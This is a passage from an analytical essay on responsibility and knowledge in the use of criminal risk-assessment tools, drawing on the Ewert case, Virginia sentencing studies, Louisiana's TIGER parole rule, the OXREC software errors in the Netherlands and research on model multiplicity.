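The federal prison ombudsman, the Office of the Correctional Investigator, found in its *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) that six years after the judgment the service had made no public response to it and was still using the tools. Nobody had yet validated a tool developed for or by Indigenous people. The service had commissioned outside experts to review the research, and their review, Olver and colleagues' *Too risky to use, or too risky not to?* (2024), covered 91 studies of 22 tools. According to the Office's summary, most tools reached at least the minimum standard of validity for Indigenous people, but most also predicted less well for them than for others.

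So Ewert had been right to doubt the tools, although the review doesn't show that they were useless. His equality claim depended on the tools overestimating risk, and lower accuracy doesn't by itself mean that they did.

According to the Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025), the service has also published studies showing that its Custody Rating Scale predicts adequately for Indigenous men and women. The scale helps set a prisoner's first security level, and a 2022 audit had criticised the service for not validating it since 2012. The scale isn't one of the five tools Ewert challenged.

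### From the institution to its officials

The judgment does not by itself show that anyone at the prison service was to blame. The duty belonged to the service, and the court asked what the service knew and did, without having to ask what any particular official was thinking. People change jobs over eighteen years. Perhaps the official who closed Ewert's grievance in 2005 honestly expected the review to settle the matter, and her successor assumed that it had. The service could then have broken its duty without either official being much to blame, even if it still owed Ewert an explanation.

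Ewert's lawyers first alleged negligence, and later misfeasance in public office, which roughly means that an official knowingly abused her power. These claims would have raised the question of individual fault more directly, but the lawyers had dropped both by the time of the trial, so no court decided whether any official had acted in bad faith.

But the judgment does help to narrow the search. Someone answered Ewert's grievances and admitted that there was no validating research, and someone promised an independent opinion but didn't get one. A former head of research testified about the concerns, which the service had known of since 2000. After years of complaints, any of these people who knew that nobody had done a study, and had the power to order one, had less excuse than Burke, who had one warning and a vendor who wouldn't have answered.

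It became harder to plead ignorance after June 2018, when the country's highest court told the service what it had to find out. A senior official who let the tools stay in use after that knew that she didn't know how well they worked. On Guerrero's principle, that is enough to blame her unless she had a good reason to keep using them. Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy would still ask whether she thought she was doing wrong. She might reply that the research was under way. The service did tell the ombudsman that changes in a university research team and difficulties in consulting Indigenous communities had delayed it. Those problems explain some of the delay, but not why the service kept using the tools in the meantime.

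Most people who handled the scores had much less power than that. A prison psychologist could not have ordered a national study, and the service's policy sometimes required her to do a risk assessment. But she could have written beside the score that nobody had shown it to be valid for Indigenous prisoners.

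## What judges and parole boards know and do in practice

Real decision-makers vary more than the imaginary judges Abbott, Burke and Castro, who all added a year because of a label. Some judges barely look at the scores, many weigh them along with everything else, and Louisiana law requires the parole board to follow them. An opaque score can excuse someone only for a decision that the score affected, so it matters how often scores affect decisions.

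The best evidence comes from Virginia. As *Assessing Risk* points out, the state doesn't rely on proprietary software, and any judge can read the worksheet. Judges who use COMPAS have less information about how their scores are calculated, so they probably know less about them than Virginia's judges know about theirs.

### What judges say

In *Judging Risk* (2020), Garrett and Monahan report a survey of Virginia's circuit judges, who handle all the state's felony cases. They mailed a short anonymous questionnaire to all 161 judges between November 2017 and January 2018, and 85 replied. Courts across the state had used a risk assessment tool in drug, larceny and fraud cases since 2002.

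Eight in ten judges said they were "familiar" or "very familiar" with the tool. About half said they always or almost always considered its result, and about a third said they usually did. About half said they relied equally on the tool and their own experience, and about a third said they relied mainly on experience. One judge reported paying "very little attention" to the worksheets, comparing their use to consulting psychics.

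These answers show how familiar the judges felt with the tool, but not what they knew about it. The questionnaire had no questions about what goes into the score or how often people with low scores reoffend. Garrett and Monahan also found almost no training on the subject. A judge who has seen hundreds of worksheets has presumably noticed that convictions add points, but she may not have noticed that being 18 rather than 50 adds more points than three convictions do. Judges who ignore the tool also had less reason to fill in a questionnaire about it, so the survey may overstate how many use it.

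Judges elsewhere seem similarly divided. Steven Chanenson and Jordan Hyatt surveyed 137 judges in 37 states, a sample they called small and unrepresentative (cited in Garrett and Monahan). Many of the judges thought their own judgment was more accurate than the scores. They were also happier to use scores to release low-risk people than to imprison high-risk ones.

A judge who ignores the risk score can't use the tool's opacity as an excuse, because the score played no part in his sentences. Whether he meets the knowledge condition depends on the facts he did use. But ignoring the score can also do harm. Virginia introduced it to keep low-risk people out of prison, so a judge who never reads it may imprison someone whom the state would rather have put on probation. He could easily have known about the recommendation, since it was on a worksheet in front of him.

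Reports from judges who said they relied equally on the tool and on experience are harder to interpret, because people aren't very good at telling what influenced them. *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* (Pruss 2021) describes an experiment in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges fictitious cases. Earlier rulings supported the defendant either strongly or weakly, and the defendant came across as either likeable or not. The defendant's character predicted the judges' decisions better than the earlier rulings did, but the judges mentioned only the law in their written reasons. A judge who reports giving a score half the weight may be just as mistaken, so finding out how scores affect judges' decisions requires looking at the sentences they impose.

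### What the scores changed in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, did this in two main ways.

The first comparison was between people whose scores were just above and just below the cutoff for "low risk". Two people a point apart on the worksheet are about equally risky, but only the one below the cutoff gets a recommendation for an alternative to the usual prison or jail term. If judges treat them differently, the recommendation is the likely cause. People just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

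The recommendation changed roughly six in every hundred decisions at the cutoff, but nobody can tell which six. If judges send 80 of 100 people just above the cutoff to prison and 74 of 100 just below it, a judge who imprisoned one of the 80 can't tell from these figures whether she would have done so without the recommendation, and her own impression may not be reliable. Judge Horne had the same difficulty in Loomis when he said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS.

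The judge doesn't know whether the score affected her decision, which is different from not knowing how the tool works. She can't find this out from Virginia's published worksheet, and she couldn't find it out from a published formula for COMPAS either.

Stevenson and Doleac also compared defendants whose crimes made them eligible for the tool with those who weren't eligible, before and after the state adopted it. If sentences changed only for the eligible group, the tool was probably the cause. They found that the average sentence hardly changed, because shorter sentences for people with low scores roughly cancelled out longer ones for people with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2023, *Online Appendix*) estimated that the tool changed the chance of incarceration and the chance of a new felony conviction within three years by about one percentage point or less each, too little to distinguish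 from zero.

The longer sentences are surprising because Virginia's tool never recommends them for these crimes. One judge in Garrett and Monahan's survey supported the tool for this reason, accurately writing that it served "to reduce and not increase incarceration recommendations". But if judges gave more time to people with high scores, some of them did what the judge in the burglary case did, although nobody had suggested it. They may have thought they were only declining to be lenient.

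The judge who wrote this comment may not have been one of them. The sentences date from the early 2000s, about fifteen years before the survey, and Stevenson and Doleac found that judges used the scores less over time.

That decline may have been sensible, since a judge who ignored the older scores gave up little information. Stevenson and Doleac calculate an AUC of 0.579 for the tool, not far above a coin toss. Their own model, with many more inputs, reached only 0.591. They think the figures are low because the tool covers only people convicted of similar, fairly minor crimes, who are hard to tell apart. Garrett and Monahan report a much larger gap for drug offenders, 12 against 44 percent, but it comes from a 2012 revalidation and probably describes the different version that Virginia adopted soon afterwards.

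The state also has a tool for sex offenders, but with this one a high score raises the top of the recommended range. People just above the cutoff got sentences about 34 percent longer than people just below it, according to Stevenson and Doleac. Yet sentences for sex offenders overall became shorter after the state adopted the tool.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gives judges political cover, because they can point to a second opinion if someone they release reoffends. Several judges told them that a judge faces far worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for imprisoning someone who wouldn't have. The suggestion about political cover is only a guess about motives, but if it is right, these judges didn't need the formula to understand what they were doing. A judge who wants to give a shorter sentence and is glad of a score that protects her knows quite well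 what she is doing, and she doesn't care whether the score is accurate.

### Young defendants and Black defendants

Virginia's sentences also show what happens when judges treat youth as a reason for leniency and the score counts it against the defendant.

Judges were clearly more lenient with young defendants. In their appendix, Stevenson and Doleac compare defendants who had the same judge, risk score and guideline sentence, and find that the young ones got sentences about 23 percent shorter. Since being young adds a lot of points, a young man usually has a shorter criminal record than an older man with the same score, and the judges seem to have taken that into account.

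A judge could arrive at such a sentence in at least two ways. She might see on the worksheet how many points came from the defendant's age and discount them. Or she might always have gone easier on 20-year-olds, without ever wondering what the tool does with age. She knows what she is correcting for only in the first case. The figures can't show how many judges fit each description.

The leniency also made up for only part of the tool's effect. After the state adopted it, young defendants' probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, and their relative sentence length rose by 12 percent. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that these increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53 percent if judges had followed every recommendation. So a judge could sincerely believe that she was as lenient with young people as ever when she had become somewhat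 less lenient since the worksheets were introduced. Most judges would want to know if they had changed in this way, but probably none of them knew.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened the gap between Black and white defendants across the state, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths. The gap did widen among the judges who responded most to the low-risk recommendation, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In the appendix, among defendants with the same judge, score and guideline sentence, Black defendants got sentences about 12 percent longer than white defendants. Some of that gap may reflect differences between their cases that the data don't capture.

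To see this problem, a judge would have to compare her own sentences over several years. An explanation of the score would not reveal it, because the problem isn't in the score. In Virginia the tool was the best documented part of the process, although the previous sections treated it as the part a judge might not understand.

### When judges depart from a score

A judge overrides a score when she departs from the recommendation that goes with it, and Virginia's judges did this often. Garrett and Monahan found that in fiscal year 2016, only 42 percent of people with low scores got the alternative sentence the tool recommended. Judges also gave alternative sentences to 23 percent of people who scored above the cutoff, for whom the tool had not recommended them. One judge gave alternative sentences to 7 percent of low-risk defendants and another to 85 percent, though some of this variation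 may come from differences in the defendants they saw.

The availability of alternatives to prison also affects judges' decisions. Seven in ten judges in the survey called the local alternatives, such as drug treatment, "less than adequate". One wrote that getting a first interview with the local mental health service took thirteen weeks. Garrett and Monahan checked this against data on treatment services and found that judges in better-served districts imposed more alternatives that involved no jail. A judge who rejects a low-risk recommendation may therefore agree that the defendant is low-risk but have no adequate alternative available.

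Such a judge usually had an alternative to prison, though she could say she had none. Awareness of alternatives is one of the four kinds of awareness that responsibility may require. The most common alternative in 2016 was supervised probation. Almost half of the alternative sentences included time in a local jail, for a year or less, while the median prison sentence for these crimes was thirty months. On Levy's view, a judge has an excuse if she really believed that prison was her only option, but that would be hard to believe with a worksheet on her desk recommending something else.

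It is harder to say whether overrides help. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. (The "AI" is presumably the same points worksheet.) When the tool recommended an alternative sentence, about 14 percent of people reoffended if the judge agreed, and almost 26 percent did if the judge incarcerated them instead. Tulane presents this as a sign that following the advice made people less likely to reoffend.

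But the same figures could mean that the judges knew something about risk that the scores missed. Suppose a judge sees 100 people with low scores and jails the 40 she notices are addicted to heroin, which isn't on the worksheet. If 26 percent of those 40 and 14 percent of the other 60 would reoffend whether or not they were jailed, the results would almost exactly match the figures in the study. Her overrides would then show that she could pick out the riskier people. On the other interpretation, she picked people more or less at random and jail made them more likely to reoffend.

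The difference probably has more than one cause. Stevenson and Doleac found that among people near the cutoff, incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. This makes it less likely that jail explains the whole difference, although their estimate includes the time people spent locked up and unable to commit most crimes.

Whether an override helps also depends on what the judge was trying to do. In the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggest other objectives. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old because of his age may know that he is likely to reoffend. If he does, a researcher who counts reoffending will record a failed override, even though the judge understood the risk and decided that other things mattered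 too.

Override figures are limited evidence of what judges know. A judge may depart from a score because she has information the tool lacks, because she has a goal other than low crime, because the nearest clinic is full, or because she is biased. The sentence looks the same in the data in each case, so we could distinguish the cases only by knowing her reasons.

### Bail and written reasons

Judges also use risk scores before trial, when they decide whom to release on bail. Evidence about bail decisions needs separate treatment because these decisions have a different purpose. The defendant has not been convicted, so the judge should not punish him and should consider only whether he will return to court and stay out of trouble until then. One might expect judges to follow scores more closely here, since the decision is mostly a prediction.

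Risk assessments change judges' decisions for a while. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required risk assessment in bail decisions. Garrett and Monahan describe research by Megan Stevenson on more than 1.5 million of the state's criminal cases, which found that the share of people released rose sharply in 2011 and then began to fall. The same thing happened after the state's supreme court introduced a new tool in 2013. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) found in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* that a new risk assessment policy in a large Texas county cut pretrial detention by 8.5 percent, but the effect lasted no more than two months.

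Pruss concludes that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than one would trust a person, doesn't fully explain how judges use risk scores. Automation bias would make judges follow the scores too much, but she cites early studies from Kentucky in which judges were more likely to override a low-risk score, and set harsher bail terms, when the defendant was Black. Virginia's sentencing figures also support her conclusion. Some judges surely defer blindly to the scores, but they aren't typical in these studies.

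A 2013 order from Kentucky's supreme court also required judges to explain in writing why they demanded cash bail from someone with a low or moderate score. According to Garrett and Monahan, some judges wrote only "flight risk" or "danger".

Virginia has no such rule for its low-risk recommendations. Six in ten of the judges surveyed thought such a rule would lead to more alternative sentences, but two thirds opposed it. One judge objected that explaining each case would take 3 to 10 minutes and be "an unnecessary drag on our criminal dockets".

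Written reasons matter more for answerability than for blame. A man who goes to prison despite a low-risk label can fairly ask what the judge saw in him that the worksheet missed, and "danger" doesn't answer his question. Writing a proper answer might also help the judge, since she would have to decide whether she was rejecting the score, rejecting the sentence that came with it, or just had nowhere else to send him. But the experiment with the federal judges suggests that the reasons she wrote down might not be the real reasons for her decision.

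### Louisiana's parole board before the 2024 law

*The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) dates the first parole tool for predicting reoffending to 1927. One of its twenty-one factors was the race or nationality of the prisoner's father.

Louisiana's tool, TIGER, began about ten years ago as a way to choose services for prisoners. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that people with the highest risk were supposed to get the most addiction counselling, therapy and job training. The state began to use the scores in parole decisions in 2018. Until 2024, board members could decide for themselves how to use them.

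Former parole board members describe using risk scores in quite different ways. Tony Marabella, a former criminal court judge, told ProPublica that he wasn't going to "throw out" someone just for being a moderate risk. He gave more weight to a prisoner's disciplinary record and completed courses. Some of his colleagues refused parole to everyone with a moderate or high score.

Marabella's approach makes sense given what TIGER counts. According to ProPublica, most of its factors come from the prisoner's past, such as his age at first arrest, and it includes nothing he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself. So Marabella was adding evidence that the score lacked, with little risk of counting anything twice. He needed only a rough list of the inputs to know this.

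The members who refused everyone above "low" are closer to the judge in the burglary case, because they chose to let the label decide and could have chosen otherwise. A member who didn't know that a prisoner's years of good conduct had no effect on his score refused him without realizing that nobody had considered those years. She might have an excuse for not knowing this at her first hearing, but it is hard to see how she would still have one after fifty hearings at which prisoners told her what they had done to change.

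### What the law requires

The 2024 law replaced these habits with a rule. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, the board may grant parole only to someone who meets five conditions. He must have had no major disciplinary offence for 36 months. He must have completed any substance abuse treatment he needs, a course such as a literacy or job skills programme, and, if his prison offers it, 100 hours of pre-release programming. He must also have a "low-risk level designation" from a validated tool that the head of the corrections department has approved.

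The label was already in the statute before the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) amended it. The earlier version had a similar list of conditions, but the list apparently made parole easier. Prisoners who met the conditions needed two votes from a panel of three, while others needed all three. Alonzo Allen, whose rating was moderate, would have needed a unanimous vote, and he won one. Now every prisoner needs a unanimous vote, and those with a moderate rating can't get parole even with one.

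The low-risk label is a condition for *granting* parole, and this part of the statute does not forbid the board to hold a hearing for someone without it. But the board told ProPublica that it had cancelled at least 70 hearings between August 1 and December 13, 2024, because of prisoners' scores, and Calvin Alexander's was one of them.

A hearing would have been of some use to Alexander, though one that can't lead to release might seem cruel or pointless. He could have challenged an error in his record, or the board could have said publicly that it would have released him. He is nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, so a sensible decision-maker could discount his score without knowing anything about the formula, as with the burglar who had a stroke in jail.

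### What a bound board knows

A board member today knows, or can easily find out, most of what she needs to know about the rule's consequences. Experts told ProPublica that a tool like TIGER might predict that 40 out of 100 people will reoffend, but can't identify which 40. So she can foresee that the rule will keep some people in prison who would not have reoffended. The statute requires her to do at least eight hours of training a year on subjects that include "data-driven decision making", but the tool itself isn't on the list.

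She has no alternative, so her excuse for Alexander's continued imprisonment is that she lacks control, which has nothing to do with TIGER's opacity. Sartorio, who doesn't think blame requires a belief in alternatives, might still blame a member who is glad of the rule and would have refused Alexander parole anyway. But a member who never heard his case has made no decision about him to be blamed for.

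The rule binds the board in only one direction, because the board can still refuse parole to a prisoner whose low rating makes him eligible. Tyrone Charles was 20 when police arrested him for armed robbery, and he got 50 years. He came before a panel at 53, presumably with a low-risk rating, since he would otherwise have had little chance of a hearing. Steve Prator, a member whose detectives had investigated the robbery when he was a police chief, cast the only vote against Charles, and ProPublica reports that this was enough to keep him in prison. Prator was as free to vote either way as a judge with an advisory score is to choose a sentence. Ignorance about TIGER could not excuse his vote, because the score was in Charles's favour.

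Both kinds of refusal show up in the figures. In the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, the board held 1,785 hearings and paroled 858 people. In the next two years it held 714 hearings and paroled 185. At its old release rate of 48 percent, the board would have paroled about 340 people from those 714 hearings, so the drop came from both fewer hearings and a lower release rate.

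The risk rule can't explain all of this. The law also lengthened the required period of good conduct and required unanimous votes, and Landry appointed five of the board's seven members. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, told ProPublica that earlier reforms had already released many of the easier cases, so a larger share of the remaining prisoners had been convicted of violent or sex offences.

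A rule that limits discretion has some merit, because outcomes can depend on who decides. In Virginia, low-risk defendants have a 7 percent chance of an alternative sentence with one judge and an 85 percent chance with another. In Louisiana, a prisoner's chances used to depend on whether the members of his panel were like Marabella. But states can reduce this dependence without letting a single score overrule everything else about a person, and TIGER is an odd choice of score. Alexander said officials had told him he could do nothing to change his rating.

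Geddes argues that as judges rely more on algorithms, statistics about similar people displace knowledge of the individual's own intentions and character. This describes sentencing in Virginia poorly, since judges there still decide largely as they choose, but it fits parole in Louisiana fairly well. The board there never got to ask Alexander about the anger management classes he had taken, the trade he had learned or the drug treatment he had enrolled in.

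Using a fixed score may also be a legal problem. The US Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after it was committed. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that tying parole to a score prisoners can't improve appears to do that, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence. It is not clear whether anyone has made this argument in court yet.

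The legislature amended the statute twice in 2025 but has so far kept the low-risk condition. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026) lists a low-risk determination among the existing requirements for prisoners who committed their crimes as juveniles. That act removed duplicate wording and a provision about reentry programmes but kept the risk requirement.

The statute doesn't name a tool and leaves it to the secretary of the corrections department to approve one. The secretary could ask what TIGER counts, whether it predicts well for 70-year-olds, and whether a tool for assigning people to classes is suitable for deciding who stays in prison. Unlike the board, the secretary could then act on the answers.

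## What developers can know about a model that learned from data

The people who built TIGER could answer many of the questions Louisiana's corrections secretary might ask about it. Developers know which records they used, which outcome they chose to predict, how the computer fitted the model, and how often the finished model was wrong. They can't tell from this alone why the model gave a particular prisoner a moderate rating. Whether they can work that out depends on the kind of model they built.

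### Points tables, regressions, forests and neural networks

The easiest risk tools to read are points tables, such as Virginia's worksheet and STATIC-99R, which is used for men accused or convicted of sex offences. Anyone with the completed form can see which answers raised the score.

A regression multiplies each fact about a person by a weight and adds up the results, as in the invented formula with arrests and age. OXREC, a tool that the Dutch probation service began using in 2018 to advise courts, is a regression with thirteen factors. As the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026) explains in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky Use of Algorithms"), OXREC's weights are public, so its developers can do this sum for anyone. Probation officers can't easily do it, because their software shows them only the result.

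A decision tree makes a prediction from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a man is under 25 and whether he has more than three arrests. One tree is easy to follow. But a random forest consists of many trees, often hundreds, each grown from a different sample of the records, and their votes are combined into one prediction. A developer could print out the man's route through every tree and still learn very little. His age might count against him in trees where a question about drugs comes first and hardly matter in the others, so no single number in the model represents how being 22 affected his score.

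A neural network turns the inputs into a set of intermediate numbers, turns those into another set, and so on until it produces a score. Each intermediate number can combine all the inputs. The developers can look up every weight, but after the first step no weight applies to a single input such as age or arrests.

Most of the court and parole tools whose workings are public are points tables or regressions. One is RisCanvi, a regression that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 and whose ratings inform parole decisions. An outside audit in 2024 recommended replacing it with a large ensemble of decision trees, so this may change. When the Dutch inspectors asked the probation service for a list of its algorithms, it named seven, and none was a neural network or a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have documented a court or parole board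 elsewhere scoring people with a language model in the way that researchers have documented these older tools.

The Dutch probation service said OXREC wasn't AI, because it doesn't keep learning, but the inspectorate thinks the EU's AI Act covers it. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What Falls under the AI Act?"), Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use OXREC as their example when they ask where classical statistics ends and AI begins. For the knowledge condition, whether OXREC counts as AI matters less than whether someone can trace a score back to its causes, which is possible with OXREC.

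### Ten models and one defendant

Even with a regression, developers can often explain how the formula produced a man's score but not why he was scored with that formula rather than another. Many formulas usually fit the records about equally well. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*, and it matters most when the formulas give the same person different scores.

Suppose a state trains ten models on the same records, and each misclassifies 33 percent of the people in a test. Five rate our burglar high risk and five do not. The state needs only one model, so it picks the one that finished training first, which rates him high risk. The judge sees that rating and gives him five years instead of four. If the state had picked one of the other five models, he would have got four years, and the model's accuracy on the test would have been the same.

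Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this with what they call *self-consistency*, the chance that two models picked at random agree about a person. If *B* models split into *B*₁ that call him high risk and *B*₀ that do not, then:

self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁/(*B*(*B* − 1))

For the burglar this is 1 − (2 × 5 × 5)/(10 × 9), or 4/9, so two models picked at random from the ten are slightly more likely to disagree about him than to agree. If nine of the ten had classified him as high risk, the figure would be 0.8, and if all ten had, it would be 1. Self-consistency doesn't measure accuracy, since all ten models can be wrong about the same man.

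Models with the same accuracy can differ widely because they can be wrong about different people. When two models disagree about whether someone will reoffend, exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong about 330 people in 1,000, they disagree about 660 when their errors don't overlap and about none when they are wrong about the same 330. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove that, in general, the share of people on whom two models disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two very accurate models can therefore disagree about only a small share of people, while two that are each wrong about a third of the time, as models of reoffending usually are, can disagree about up to two thirds.

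### How often models disagree on real records

Marx and colleagues measured the disagreement in eight sets of American records, each covering between 5,380 and 114,522 people. The outcomes were new arrests of various kinds and, in one set, missed court dates. For each set, they found the most accurate linear model (a family that includes points tables and regressions), then searched for others whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher.

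Between 4 and 53 percent of people, depending on the set of records, got a different prediction from at least one rival model, including 44 percent in ProPublica's COMPAS data. No single rival changed that many predictions in the COMPAS data, but one changed 17 percent. Marx and colleagues trained these models themselves, so the figures describe the records behind the COMPAS debate, not COMPAS's own formula.

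They also print two models that make opposite predictions about one person. Both models have an error rate of 32.7 percent on the training records and 33.4 percent on new ones, and they agree about almost everyone else. Being 25 or younger has a weight of 0.5 in the model that predicts a new arrest and 10.3 in the other. A developer could truthfully tell a young defendant that his age had hardly counted if she had deployed the first model, or that it had counted a lot if she had deployed the second. She would have the whole formula in either case, but the accuracy figures would not show that one account of why young men reoffend was better than the other.

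Cooper and colleagues held the method fixed and varied the records instead. They drew 101 random samples from the COMPAS training data, trained a random forest on each, and compared the forests' predictions for people who were not in that data. About half of those people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 forests predicted a different outcome from the rest. For nearly a quarter, the forests split more or less evenly, so the label any one forest gave them was close to random.

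Even if a developer trains on all the records a state holds, rather than random samples of them, those records are themselves a sample, because they depend on which years the state kept and whom the police arrested. A slightly different set would have been just as legitimate.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether unstable predictions affect Black defendants more than white defendants. For violent rearrests in the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 73 percent of Black defendants and 37 percent of white defendants. Cooper and colleagues found almost no difference in self-consistency between racial groups in the same data, but they used a different kind of model and a different way of generating competing models. The results could both be right, but neither is a safe basis for a general claim about race.

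Tools that give percentages have the same problem. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that models with nearly the same performance can assign one person substantially different risk estimates. A judge may take "43 percent" as a more careful estimate than "high", even though a model that performs about as well could have given a very different number.

The newest result is more reassuring. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi using records of about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons. They trained 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, then tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70 percent of these people. On average, two models gave the same prediction for 91 percent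 of people, although the models' weights varied widely. By their formula, this average could have been as low as 55 percent for 78 models that were each wrong about a third of the time.

Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the cutoff. Singh and Castillo suggest that the high agreement may be partly due to their requirements that a worse record raise the estimated risk and progress in prison lower it. These requirements rule out some of the stranger formulas that fit the data.

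But their 30 percent is probably a minimum, because they counted disagreement only among the models they had found, and the Catalan models may have rivals that nobody has looked for. Marx and colleagues instead searched for a rival that would change each person's prediction. When they tried a looser search on the COMPAS data, with 1,100 ordinary regressions, they found that only 10 percent of people were affected instead of 44 percent.

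All these studies required training extra models and comparing them. A developer can do this without much difficulty and then act on the result. Cooper and colleagues propose giving no prediction when self-consistency is low. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models assigns him, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. In their test, this wrongly flagged 28 percent of the people who stayed out of prison, compared with 43 percent when their simple models were used singly. But it also missed 31 percent of those who went back, compared with 17 percent. Whether that is better overall depends on how one weighs an unnecessary year in prison against a new crime.

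A developer who has never checked whether other models perform as well as hers doesn't know something she could find out. If she checks, she can learn that the burglar is one of the people for whom good models give different predictions, but not which five models are right about him.

### Errors that testing would have found

Finding other errors requires no theory of learning. When the Dutch inspectors compared OXREC's published formula with the probation service's software, they found three faults, all present since the service began using the tool in 2018.

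- The programmers had swapped the formula for people in detention with the one for people who were not. This made the estimates too low for the first group and too high for the second.
- The software treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as if they had not been detained. (Because of the swap, this mistake happened to cancel out for them.)
- For general reoffending, the weight for drug problems was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made the estimates for people with drug problems too low.

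The service had also defined eleven of the formula's thirteen factors differently from the original study. For example, the study counted only people with paid work as employed, but the Dutch version also counted people who volunteered or looked after children. The service had dropped migration background as a factor by giving every person 30.75 percent of its weight, the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners whose records the developers had used to train the model. It had dropped severe mental illness by treating everyone as if they had none.

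To measure the combined effect, the inspectors ran every possible combination of answers through both versions of the calculation. For general reoffending, 21 percent of the combinations came out in a different category, about 14 percent too low and 7 percent too high. The typical underestimate was about 5 percentage points, which would lower a 52 percent chance, just inside "high", to 47 percent, which is "medium". For violent reoffending, about 6 percent of the combinations came out in a different category.

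These are shares of possible combinations of answers, not of defendants, and some combinations are surely much more common than others. Nobody knows how many people got the wrong label. The service used OXREC more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and 97 published court rulings mention its results. The inspectorate did not examine whether the mistakes had changed anyone's sentence.

The correct formula was in a scientific journal, and anyone could have worked out one prisoner's score by hand and compared it with the software's output, so neither secrecy nor complexity caused this failure. The inspectors found that the service had too few software tests to catch the fault and nobody in charge of maintaining its algorithms. Meanwhile, probation officers heard in a training podcast that their own judgment without OXREC was about as reliable as tossing a coin. The service has since suspended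 the tool and wants to bring it back once the improvements are in place.

A judge who read "medium" in a probation report had no realistic way of discovering that it came from the wrong formula. The people who wrote the software were in a different position. They presumably didn't know that they had swapped the two formulas, but every programmer knows that new software often contains mistakes, and that one finds them by testing. They were ignorant of this fault without being ignorant of the need to look for faults. In Holly Smith's terms, failing to test was a benighting act, and an unusually clear one because a test would have worked. (Burke's letter to a secretive vendor probably would not have.)

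A comparable case in the United States went better. The First Step Act of 2018 required the federal prisons to adopt a risk tool, which became PATTERN. The U.S. Department of Justice notes that the act also required the department to review the tool and publish the results every year. Two outside consultants took on the review in August 2020. The department reports that when they first examined the data and code, they found several discrepancies in how PATTERN scored, coded and specified its risk items. It published an account of these in 2021. The developers seem to have been no more careful than the Dutch programmers, but because the law required others to check their work, the mistakes came out within a few years of its passage, rather than seven years after the tool went into use, as in the Dutch case.

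Testing can also show that a correctly programmed tool predicts poorly. Singh and Castillo found that RisCanvi missed 84 percent of the people who went back to prison after their release in 2019. Its overall accuracy was still 71.5 percent, because most people don't go back, and a tool that rates nearly everyone low risk is right most of the time. A developer who knew only the overall accuracy would have badly misjudged what the tool could do.

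### What testing leaves unknown

OXREC's developers could not have learned from any test whether a particular man with a 40 percent estimate would reoffend. Better records would reduce the uncertainty that comes from missing information, but some uncertainty would remain whatever the developers did, because whether a man commits another burglary may depend on whom he happens to meet the week he gets out.

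With neural networks, developers also lack an account of how the model gets from the inputs to the score. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to supply one. They have found patterns inside large networks that correspond to recognisable concepts, and have sometimes followed how one pattern leads to another on the way to an answer. Such accounts are still partial. By late 2026 developers could not, as a matter of routine, give a complete and reliable explanation of why a large network had produced a particular output, and a court that adopted one for risk scores would be relying on something its makers understood only in part. (Explanation methods, which report the inputs that mattered most in one case, are less ambitious and have problems of their own.)

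This gap is less relevant to judges today than discussions of black boxes suggest, because most of the tools they use are simple enough for a developer to trace by hand. The things those developers can't know are mostly about people, and they couldn't learn them even from a perfectly transparent formula.

### Scores that help to cause reoffending

Developers of both simple and complex models tend not to know how much of the reoffending in their records was caused by the sentences themselves. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024), in *Making a Murderer*, argue that a high score can help cause the crime it predicts. They imagine Tyler, an 18-year-old with no record who is arrested for possessing methamphetamine with intent to sell. A tool rates him high risk, so the judge rules out probation and sentences him to five years in prison. There, a cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang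 for protection. Within six months of his release, he shoots a man during a robbery for the gang, and the records would count the tool's prediction as correct.

The argument requires that scores affect sentences and that prison makes at least some people more likely to reoffend. For the second point, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies that compare similar offenders with and without prison terms, and they mention the usual explanations, such as lost jobs, broken family ties and the company of other prisoners.

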